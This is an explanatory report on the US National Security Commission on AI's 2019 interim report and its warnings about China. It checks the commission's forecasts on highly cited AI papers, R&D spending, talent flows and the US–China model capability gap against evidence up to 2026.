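# The November 2019 interim report of the US National Security Commission on AI: its warnings about China and how they fared

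## The commission and what its 2019 report claimed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent US federal commission that advised Congress and the president on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security from March 2019 to October 2021. Its 15 members came from technology companies, universities and government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The commission sent its *Interim Report* to Congress on 4 November 2019. The *Interim Report* warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI over the following decade and named China as the most serious competitor.

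### Origin, members and timetable

Representative Elise Stefanik of New York introduced a bill for a national AI commission in March 2018, as she recalled at a September 2020 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). Congress adopted the idea in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It asked the commission to consider how to advance American AI to meet the country's security and defence needs, and listed national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage among the subjects to examine. The mandate therefore included competition from the start, and it did not ask for a neutral measurement of China.

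According to *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. They included four technology executives: Andrew Moore of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Jassy (then head of Amazon's cloud business) and Safra Catz (Oracle's chief executive). Other members included Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, and Jason Matheny, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

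The timetable slipped early. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) gave the legal deadline for a first report as February 2019, a month before the commission began work. The commission's own briefing sheet, NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), scheduled the interim report for May. It came in November, after about eight months of work. Congress then gave the commission an extra year, which moved the final report from October 2020 to March 2021. In the interim report, the commissioners wrote that they could not yet make final recommendations or attach dollar figures to their priorities.

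### China's plan and the five trendlines

Much of the report responds to the Chinese government's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of bringing the country's AI theory, technology and applications to a world-leading level by 2030, and of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The commission quoted that passage in an endnote and put the 2030 goal on the first page of its analysis. It presented the plan as a declaration of intent, which is little evidence of whether a country will achieve its goals. But the commission's own central warning included a similar date and a similar idea of a single "primary" centre.

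The commissioners built the report in layers. Seven principles come first, on which all of them agreed:

- Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
- The government must urgently adopt AI for defence and security.
- Companies and officials share responsibility for the country's safety.
- People remain essential, including talent from abroad.
- Free inquiry must survive any effort to protect technology.
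- Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
- American use of AI must reflect American values, the rule of law among them.

The report then sets out five "lines of effort" for the government, covering research funding, military and intelligence use of AI, talent, the protection of American technology, and international cooperation. The commission made 27 initial judgments under these headings.

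The report has a short passage on "trendlines of concern" between the principles and the lines of effort. It covers five areas in which the commission saw trends as unfavorable to the United States, and it contains most of the report's claims about China. On research and development, the commission wrote that China had increased its total spending thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, and it cited a projection that China would outspend the United States within ten years. It also included a forecast by Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10% of research papers in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% by 2025.

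On commercial competition, the commission thought Chinese technology firms were about to become leaders in applied AI, in fields such as healthcare, education and e-commerce. It described a "national team" of companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, that the Chinese state was enlisting for national goals, and wrote that the global reach and sophistication of these firms "may soon eclipse American counterparts". The third trendline was military-civil fusion, the Chinese Communist Party's policy of turning civilian and commercial technology to military use. The fourth, military modernisation, covered Chinese work on swarming, decision support and increasingly autonomous weapons, along with new research bodies in China and Russia that resemble DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The last was global talent. The commission pointed to Chinese recruitment abroad and friendlier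 immigration rules in other countries, and saw early signs that the United States might be becoming less attractive to the best researchers.

The five trendlines are different kinds of claims. The first contains forecasts with numbers and dates, which can be checked. The second contains a forecast whose only date is "soon". The two military trendlines are descriptions of efforts already under way, with no specific predictions, and the talent trendline is a statement of concern.

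### A conditional warning

The interim report's central warning was that the United States "could lose its status as the primary base" for the world's AI research, development and application "in the coming decade" unless current trends reversed.

This is a conditional forecast that the United States "could" lose its lead if nobody reverses the trends. If the country still leads when the decade ends in late 2029, judging the forecast will depend on what happened to those trends. If the government and American companies had reversed them, the forecast would be untested, and the commission could fairly reply that warnings are meant to be acted on. If the trends had continued, the warning would seem mistaken, though not strictly false, because it said only that a loss "could" follow. It would be clearly right only if the trends continued and the United States lost its lead.

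So the sentence is almost impossible to refute on its own, but a reader can check whether the trends behind it were real and continued, and whether the dated forecasts came true.

The commission did not define "primary base" or choose a measure for it, which makes it hard to say what would count as losing. Research, development and application need not have the same leader. One country might publish the best papers while another uses the technology more widely. The commission concentrated on "narrow" AI systems, which do particular jobs, and set aside artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the intellectual tasks that people can do. In an endnote, it called its judgments preliminary and said that a full comparison of Chinese and American capabilities was beyond the report's scope.

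### What the commission said in America's favour

Two pages after the warning, the commission listed American advantages. US universities remained the top centres for AI research and held six of the top ten places in one count of papers at leading conferences in 2018. About 80% of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed on, including Chinese students. The country had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest competitor, and three-quarters of the world's top 100. Of the 32 private AI companies then valued above $1 billion, 17 were American. The American advantage was even larger when the comparison included US allies and China's partners.

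The commission also thought that China's general advantage from data "may be overstated", although a popular argument of the time held that China would win because it had more data. Better algorithms would need less data, and artificially generated data could replace or supplement real data. Data is also useful only for particular purposes, so records of what Chinese consumers buy are excellent for understanding those consumers but perhaps for little else. The commission granted that authoritarian governments can gather data with little regard for privacy, and that this may help in a field such as genomics.

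The chapter on military use contains a claim that is much harder to reconcile with all this. The commission wrote, without qualification, that strategic competitors "have caught up with the United States technologically" and threaten its military superiority. In context, the claim is about military technology in general. It follows a history of American advantages in guided weapons, stealth and satellite navigation, and the commission went on to present AI as the way to get ahead again. The commission offered no measurements to support the claim. Quoting it as a finding that China had caught up in AI by 2019 is a misreading that the rest of the report contradicts.

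### The launch

Schmidt and Work met reporters on the day of release, and both declined to say who was ahead. "We tried not to have a scorecard", Work said, as quoted in FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. Schmidt thought it fairly apparent that China led in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology, but he denied that this put China ahead overall. He said invention was still happening in the West, above all in the United States, while China might well be faster to adopt certain technologies at scale. He described China to C4ISRNET as a "fast follower" that quickly picks up American innovations.

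None of this amounts to a finding that China was winning, as FedScoop's headline correctly conveyed. Other coverage was less accurate. In *Collaborate or Isolate?*, published in Fortune the next day, Elegant (2019) stated that the Chinese government invests more in AI than the US government does. The commission had not established that. In an endnote, it described large gaps in the data, with estimates of China's public spending on AI research ranging from a few billion dollars to tens of billions. Elegant also reported that the commission said the two countries should set standards for responsible AI together, but the commission had expressed only tentative interest in talks. MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to "get AI right" — and fast — says government group* gave China's target year as 2040 instead of 2030.

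Schmidt's language hardened within a year. At the September 2020 hearing, he told the House Armed Services Committee that China was "no longer a near peer" and had become a peer, within a year or two of the United States, though he still thought the Chinese were not leaders in most cases. This later judgment is not evidence of what the 2019 report claimed.

### Commercial interest and the language of a race

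Some commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from their advice. NSCAI called for significant Pentagon investment in cloud and computing platforms, urged the government to buy proven commercial AI, and favoured partnerships with industry to give researchers cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services. According to internal emails in the file that opens with NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020), Catz and Jassy were in the working group on national security applications, and Schmidt, Moore and Horvitz were in the one on research.

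That is a conflict of interest, because the people giving the advice had a stake in it. The public record cannot settle whether that stake shaped the advice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group, asked the commission for its records in September 2019 and sued two weeks later. Levine reports that, by EPIC's count, the commission had by then held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100 briefings in six months, all in private. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission. In June 2020 he ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that it must also open its meetings. The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public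 Meeting* (2020), more than eight months after the interim report.

The lawsuit produced thousands of pages, but officials had redacted most of the relevant material. The memo comparing American and Chinese research refers to two shared conclusions from the international literature, but both are redacted, as are the summaries of the working groups' discussions. The emails show where the executives sat but not what they argued for.

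Some of the advice does not look like industry lobbying. The commission wanted far more public money for basic research, partly to slow the movement of academics into companies and to pull research away from commercial problems. It also worried about American institutions' ties to Chinese firms that build surveillance systems. Outside reviewers mostly approved. CSET published a favourable assessment, and *Artificial Intel* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found "a lot to like". Both organisations had some ties to the commission, however. Matheny ran CSET, and the commission's advisers included Elsa Kania and Paul Scharre, who had both published at CNAS. Schmidt and Work did not address the commercial question in the launch remarks that FedScoop and C4ISRNET reported.

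The other complaint is about framing. "We are in a strategic competition", the commissioners wrote near the start, and they drew comparisons with Sputnik and the Apollo programme. Elegant counted more than 50 mentions of China. Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, told MuckRock that the interim report held enough "alarming content" to show where the commission was heading. The fullest version of the argument appeared in The Nation in 2021 and was about the final report. *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* accused the commission of reviving Cold War habits, including the claim of a weapons "gap". It predicted an arms race, the diversion of money from medicine and climate, and discrimination against Chinese scholars, but did not raise the commissioners' business interests.

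The 2019 report also included proposals for cooperating with China. The commission wrote that the choice between cooperating with China and disentangling from it "need not be a binary one". It proposed that American diplomats be open to working with China and Russia on AI safety, and it was considering an agreement that would bar AI from authorising the launch of nuclear weapons. It suggested unofficial or semi-official meetings between American and Chinese researchers on safety problems, and joint work with all countries in areas such as cancer treatment and disaster relief. It took seriously the concern that imprecise investigations cast suspicion on people because of their ethnic or national origin. At the launch, Schmidt went further than the text, telling C4ISRNET that cutting off Chinese researchers and graduate students "would hurt the United States".

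Still, only two of the 27 judgments concern cooperation beyond America's allies and partners, and the commission described both as things it was exploring. The report did use a race framing, which Congress had helped to create, and critics are wrong only if they treat that framing as the report's whole view of China. The framing does affect how to read the forecasts, because describing a contest tends to make every Chinese gain look like an American loss. Some of the trendlines, such as China's rising research budget, could be accurate without the United States having lost anything.

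Only a few of the report's claims can be checked against later events. The table lists each of these with its date, counting relative dates from November 2019.

| Claim | How firmly the commission put it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China overtakes the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers | Quoted from Cady and Etzioni: "poised to overtake" | 2020 |
| China overtakes the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers | Same forecast | 2025 |
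| China passes the United States in total research and development spending | Cited projection | Within ten years, so by about 2029 |
| Chinese technology firms eclipse American ones in global reach and sophistication | "May" | "Soon", with no year |
| The United States loses its place as the main base for AI | "Could", if nobody reverses current trends | By about 2029 |

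## The forecasts about research papers, spending and talent

The interim report took its most precise forecast, about the most-cited AI papers, from Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (March 2019). The original sentence began with "If current trends continue". The commission left those words out and introduced the rest with "one study found", so Congress read a projection as though it were a result.

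### How Cady and Etzioni made the forecast

Cady and Etzioni took more than two million AI papers, published up to the end of 2018, from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly work. They counted any journal or conference paper that the database filed under "artificial intelligence". They ranked each year's papers by estimated citations and calculated each country's share of the top 10% and the top 1%.

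Cady and Etzioni assigned papers to countries mainly by the web addresses of the authors' institutions. They counted an institution as American if its address ended in .edu or .com, and as Chinese if its address ended in .cn or .hk or its name included "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven terms such as "Beijing" or "Wuhan". A paper needed only one author at an American or Chinese institution to count for that country, and a joint paper counted once for each. This rule treated Alibaba as American because it has a .com address, and it left out US government laboratories with .gov addresses. Cady and Etzioni thought the .com problem was small, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation.

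The American share of the most-cited 10% of papers had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would catch up in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%. The 10% forecast needed a gap of 2.5 percentage points to close in about two years. The 1% forecast was much bolder, because it extended a five-year trend seven years ahead. The 2018 figures came from a database snapshot dated 21 February 2019, so papers from that year had had at most fourteen months to collect citations.

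### What happened to the most-cited papers

China did pass the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers, and on one count it had done so before Cady and Etzioni published. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* draws on six merged databases, one of them in Chinese, and uses a trained classifier to pick out the AI papers. On that count, the United States led from 2010 to 2015 and China moved ahead in 2016. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, and allowed three years for citations to build up. China also led in that data in 2022, the latest year covered. In May 2021, Etzioni and Jiangjiang Yang published an update, which CSET cites as "China is closing in on the US in AI research". The title suggests that China was still behind on their count.

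So the 10% forecast came true, and the date depends on the database.

The 1% forecast is harder to settle because papers from 2025 are still collecting citations. Under Poleg's three-year wait, nobody could count them before 2028. In September 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters to predict the balance of such papers over three years, but the organisers voided the question in January 2022 because the dataset it relied on was ending.

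The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, provides the nearest substitute by identifying the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Authors at American institutions contributed to 64 of the 2021 papers and 46 of the 2024 papers, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. The top 100 is a far smaller group than the top 1%, which would be about 2,600 of the 258,000 AI papers published in 2024.

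Counting Hong Kong as part of China could change that result. Cady and Etzioni did so by treating .hk addresses as Chinese, but Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately and lists it with 15 of the 2024 papers. If six or more of those 15 had no author in mainland China, China, as Cady and Etzioni defined it, was already ahead.

The American lead in the top 100 shrank from 31 papers to 5 in three years, and a straight line through the four annual figures would put China ahead in 2025. But most of the narrowing came from the United States losing 18 places. China gained 8, 7 of them in 2024, and one good year is weak evidence of a trend. The 1% forecast therefore remains open, though the two countries look close enough that 2025 was a reasonable guess.

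| Measure | Latest year | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of AI papers, merged databases (CSET) | 2021 | China, since 2016 |
| Top 10% of AI papers, OpenAlex (Poleg) | 2022 | China |
| Top 5% of AI papers (CSET) | 2019 | Level |
| Papers at 13 top AI conferences (CSET) | 2019 | United States, 51% to 31% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | United States, 46 to 41, with Hong Kong separate |

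The years differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the American lead has tended to last longer where the bar is higher.

### Why the counts disagree

CSET found that in 2021 American-Chinese collaborations made up 28% of the highly cited AI papers with an American author and about 17% of those with a Chinese one. Because both percentages count the same joint papers, they imply that China had roughly 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Excluding the joint papers raises the ratio to about 1.9, so China's lead in highly cited papers does not depend on work done with Americans. CSET also traced much of China's rise to papers with no foreign co-author.

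The definition of the field matters more. CSET compared its results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks critical technologies. The comparison covered the top 10% of papers in two branches of AI, machine learning and natural language processing, which deals with human language. CSET found the United States ahead in both branches, even though its own figures put China ahead in AI as a whole. ASPI found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in natural language processing. The two groups used different databases and calculated citation thresholds differently. ASPI also searched for keywords, while CSET used subject labels, and ASPI split the credit for a joint paper among its authors, while CSET gave each country full credit. Because the methods differed in all four ways, the comparison cannot show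 which difference caused the conflicting results.

Researchers also tend to cite papers from their own country. In CSET's earlier figures, highly cited Chinese papers drew only 35% of their citations from outside China, and American papers kept a lead in citations from abroad. A large and growing research community will push its country's papers up the rankings even if foreigners read them no more than before. Cady and Etzioni knew this could happen and planned to look into it.

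Unpublished research is a bigger problem. Companies working without university partners wrote 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 and six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, yet companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Their best work earns no citations because it is unpublished. This probably hides more American research than Chinese, since companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones. A count of top papers was a fair proxy for who was doing the leading research in 2019, but by 2026 it mostly reflects the work of universities.

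### Research spending

The spending forecast was that China would pass the United States in total research and development (R&D) spending within ten years. The commission also cited a thirtyfold rise in Chinese R&D spending from 1991 to 2015, which is an average increase of about 15% a year.

The commission took its figures from R&D Magazine's 2018 forecast. The magazine's *2018 Global R&D Funding Forecast Snapshot* (2018) called China's earlier increases "basically unsustainable" and put the country's current growth at about 6.7% a year, still more than twice the American rate. The commission repeated the thirtyfold rise without mentioning the slowdown.

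How soon one country catches another depends on the gap between them and the difference in their growth rates. If the United States spends U and grows at rate u, and China spends C and grows at rate c, then after t years they are level when U(1+u)^t = C(1+c)^t. Taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(U/C) / (ln(1+c) − ln(1+u))

*Cross-National Comparisons of R&D Performance*, from NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, provides good inputs for 2019. In 2017 the United States spent $549 billion on R&D and China $496 billion, after annual growth of 4.3% and 12.8% respectively since 2010. The formula divides ln(549/496), or 0.102, by the difference in log growth rates, 0.120 minus 0.042, or 0.078. The result is 1.3 years, so at those rates China would have been ahead in 2019, the year the commission reported.

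Other inputs from the period give other dates. Eos, a science news magazine, reported in January 2018 on figures for 2015.

| Starting figures | Growth per year, China and US | Years to crossing | China's first year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: US $497bn, China $409bn (Eos) | 18% and 4% | 1.5 | 2017 |
| 2017: US $549bn, China $496bn (NCSES) | 12.8% and 4.3% | 1.3 | 2019 |
| The same, with growth as R&D Magazine described it | 6.7% and 3.3% | 3.1 | 2021 |

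All three dates were too early, and "within ten years" was a cautious forecast by comparison. The dates were wrong partly because Chinese growth slowed and partly because statisticians later lowered their estimates of China's past spending. By 2023 the estimate for 2018 was $465 billion, less than NCSES had reported for 2017. The gap in 2019 was therefore wider than the official tables showed at the time.

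China overtook the United States in R&D spending in 2024. Figures released in March 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) put Chinese spending that year at 102% of American spending at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (Ostertag, 2026) gives the totals as $1.03 trillion and $1.01 trillion. In September 2025, the *Global R&D Funding Forecast Preview 2025* (R&D World, 2025), from the successor to R&D Magazine, still expected China to overtake the United States by 2026.

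At market exchange rates, however, China's spending was about 50% of America's in 2024, according to the OECD, up from 44% in 2014 and 8% in 2004. If the ratio kept rising at its 2014–2024 pace, China would need more than fifty years to match America's spending.

The true figure is probably somewhere between the one at market exchange rates and the one at purchasing power parity. Exchange rates miss the fact that a laboratory pays its staff in local wages, which go further in China. But a laboratory may also buy instruments and chips at world prices, and purchasing power parity is based on prices across the whole economy, not on research costs. A critic quoted by Eos argued that it exaggerates what Chinese research can do, and pointed out that the 1.76 trillion yuan China spent in 2017 was worth $278 billion at the exchange rate. The OECD's figure, which puts China at 102% of US spending,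 assumes that 3.5 yuan buy as much as a dollar. At 4 yuan, China would be at between 90% and 95%, and by simple proportion the two countries would be level at about 3.6.

The commission wrote of "absolute" spending without naming a method of comparison, but R&D Magazine states its totals at purchasing power parity, so that is the fair test. By that measure, the forecast came true about five years early, though the margin is too small to be reliable. At exchange rates, it has not come true, and nothing suggests it will by 2029.

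The total covers every field, so it is a poor measure of AI spending. It also combines basic research with product development. In 2017, according to the NCSES figures, 84% of Chinese spending went on developing products and processes and about 6%, or $27 billion, on basic research. The United States spent $91.5 billion on basic research. China caught up while total American spending was still growing. Ostertag calculates that American spending grew by 4.4% a year in the five years after 2019, down from 5.7% in the five years before.

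### Talent

The commission gave no date or number for its talent warning. It wrote of "troublesome signs" that the country's ability to "attract and keep" top people might be weakening, but two pages later it listed among America's advantages that 80% of foreign computer science doctoral graduates stayed in the country. Its evidence for the warning was thin. It cited a Canadian visa scheme that had drawn several thousand people from the United States, and a fall in new international students across all subjects at American colleges, from 300,743 in 2015 to 271,738 in 2017.

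Keeping people and attracting them have since gone separate ways, so it helps to judge them separately.

The best evidence on whether the United States keeps its Chinese AI researchers comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank that followed up on a 2019 sample of 675 leading AI researchers. Of the 100 who were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions by December 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The loss was a little over 2% a year, through a period of trade war, pandemic and investigations of Chinese scientists. The Carnegie Endowment puts the long-run stay rate of Chinese students who come for doctorates at around 90%, so 87% looks like little change. However, the sample is small, and everyone in it already had a career in the United States by 2019,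 so it doesn't show whether students finishing doctorates in 2025 will stay.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Together, those figures imply that arrivals had already fallen by about 45% by 2024, before the 80% drop in 2025. The net flow, arrivals minus departures, was still positive in 2025 but 92% below its 2022 peak. The data come from Zeki, a firm that identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. Someone who moved in 2025 may not be recorded as having moved until their next paper comes out, so later editions could show a smaller drop for 2025.

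The United States still has by far the most such people in Zeki's data, with about 220,000 against 50,000 in India, the next largest. But Zeki leaves out China, so its figures cannot show whether researchers who once would have gone to America now go to China or stay there, which was the commission's worry. In *It's Official*, published by the Association of American Universities, Hourihan writes that China has pulled well ahead of the West in its number of AI researchers, though a headcount does not show where the best of them work.

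The commission's warning about keeping established researchers has been wrong so far, but its warning about attracting new ones looks right. The steepest fall in arrivals came six years after the report, which somewhat weakens its case. If that fall is real and lasts, its effects will appear slowly, because most of the researchers who would have arrived in 2025 were years away from their best-known work.

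## The warning that the United States could lose its lead

The commission based its warning about the decade to 2029 partly on the argument that if Chinese technology firms eclipsed American ones, they would gain "the data, resources, and market power required to lead in AI". It expected the Chinese state to work toward the same lead through its "national team" of companies, which also included iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company. These firms supported national laboratories in fields such as deep learning and brain-inspired computing.

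### How the judgment hardened by 2021

In 2019 the commission still described American companies as world leaders in AI research and in some applications. The final report of March 2021 treated a Chinese lead within a decade as a real possibility. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They also wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States within a decade. That statement is easy to misquote as a forecast that China would succeed.

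The letter contains little evidence for the change. Schmidt and Work cited only China's "plans, resources, and progress", and did not name the areas in which it was a peer or the applications in which it led. Their most concrete worry, American dependence on a single foreign chip plant, concerned American supply, not the quality of Chinese AI.

The commission had promised in 2019 that the final report would include "a more complete assessment" of American advantages and weaknesses. The final report's technical chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, divides AI into talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Scoring the United States and China on each would have largely kept that promise, but the chapter uses the list only to explain the technology. Neither the chapter nor the letter compares the two countries, so a reader cannot tell from them whether China had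 advanced since 2019 or the commission had only become more worried.

Schmidt already held a firm view when he signed the letter. Six months earlier, he had told Congress that China was within a year or two of the United States. This was one person's estimate, but it is the closest thing to a baseline for later measurements.

### The technology the commission expected

The commission concentrated on narrow AI systems. Its technical appendix reported "a growing consensus" that current statistical methods had significant limits and that "new fundamental approaches will be needed". The appendix presented deep learning, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, mainly as a way to solve particular problems with large sets of hand-labelled examples. It described what such a network learns as "typically shallow". The commission looked for progress in methods that needed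 fewer labels, such as training by reward in simulated environments or learning a new task from a few examples. The appendix did not mention general language models, which learn from huge amounts of ordinary text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions.

The commission came close in places to predicting the rise of language models. It listed "self-supervised" learning, in which a system makes its own training exercises from unlabelled data, among the subjects that more federal money could advance. Language models learn this way, by predicting the next piece of a text. By 2021 the commission was citing the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and admitted that few people would have predicted such systems five years earlier. But it still expected the next decade of research to focus on building existing knowledge into AI systems, on new ways of learning and on making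 systems more robust. Its main example of a possible use for better language systems was translating obscure languages.

Narrow AI favours companies with many customers and plenty of data about them, which the commission had emphasised as Chinese strengths. General models depend more on computing power, capital and a few very strong research teams, where American companies had the advantage. The interim report therefore probably made China look closer to the lead than it was in general models, the technology that came to matter most.

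Two of the commission's cautions have proved more accurate. It doubted the value of China's consumer data, and shopping records turned out to be of little use for language models. Schmidt and Work worried in 2021 that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, which describes the years after 2022 fairly well.

### How to calculate a gap in months

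After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, general language models became the main measure of the race. Testers compare models by giving them the same problems and combining the results into a single score. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

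An analyst can convert a difference in scores into time by finding when American models reached the level of the best Chinese one. The answer depends on the method, because companies release models at irregular intervals and the scores rarely match exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods: finding the leading American model that scores just below the Chinese one, finding the one that scores just above it, or fitting smooth lines to the data and measuring the distance between them.

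The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and it shows how much the rule matters. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 142.7 only five weeks earlier. R1 was therefore about four months behind by comparison with o1-mini and about one month behind by comparison with o1. A trend line gives an answer in between. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so:

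gap in months = 12 × (difference in score) / 14

By this formula, o1's lead of 3.3 points was worth a little under three months.

R1 also needed little computing power for its score. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet R1 scored almost 14 points higher. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI announced a month after R1, scored about the same as R1 with nearly ninety times the computation. That comparison somewhat overstates R1's efficiency, because DeepSeek had trained it to reason step by step.

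The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. It then looks for the values that best fit the results under this rule, where p is the chance that the model solves the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where a model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 400 extra points multiply its odds of success by ten. In its April 2026 tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so V4 Pro would succeed about once in fifteen attempts at a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

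CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

Still, the figure depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% in cybersecurity and 46% to its 79% in abstract reasoning. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, and V4 Pro took only one test in each of those two, so two of its nine tests carry about two-fifths of the weight. CAISI is also an interested party, since it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But Epoch has no such role, and its figures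 are similar.

### The gap from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch's index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, while models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, scored about 145. At 14 points a year, that gap of about nine points equals seven to eight months.

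According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), the Stanford AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and the gap had "largely closed". But a small percentage difference in scores can represent a long delay, because the zero point on scales like Epoch's and CAISI's is arbitrary. Gemini 3 Pro's lead was about 6% of its score on Epoch's scale, and GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro was 37% of its score on CAISI's, yet both leads work out at seven or eight months.

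In most of the later measures from 2026, China trails the United States by four to eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and described it as comparable to the best American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman and McGuire (2026) put China further behind.

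| What analysts compared | Date | Gap behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Best open-weight models against closed ones (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Chinese models after Kimi K3 (Froman and McGuire) | July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |

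Epoch also found that the open-weight models were eight points behind, so they trailed by about as much in capability as the Chinese models had in late 2025. The gap in months shrank because the leaders were improving faster. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would have taken about seven months. If the four-month and eight-point figures are both right, the top score was rising at about 24 points a year in early 2026.

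Government tests of Kimi K3 also show that a gap measured in months can understate the difference in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, and cybersecurity has been one of the weaker subjects for some Chinese models.

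By December 2026 the strongest public models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was among the strongest open models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

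### Open models, money and use

China's lead in open-weight models matters because companies can download them, adapt them and build them into their own products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China opened an investigation after learning that American companies were adopting Chinese models, and took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price customers wanted. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

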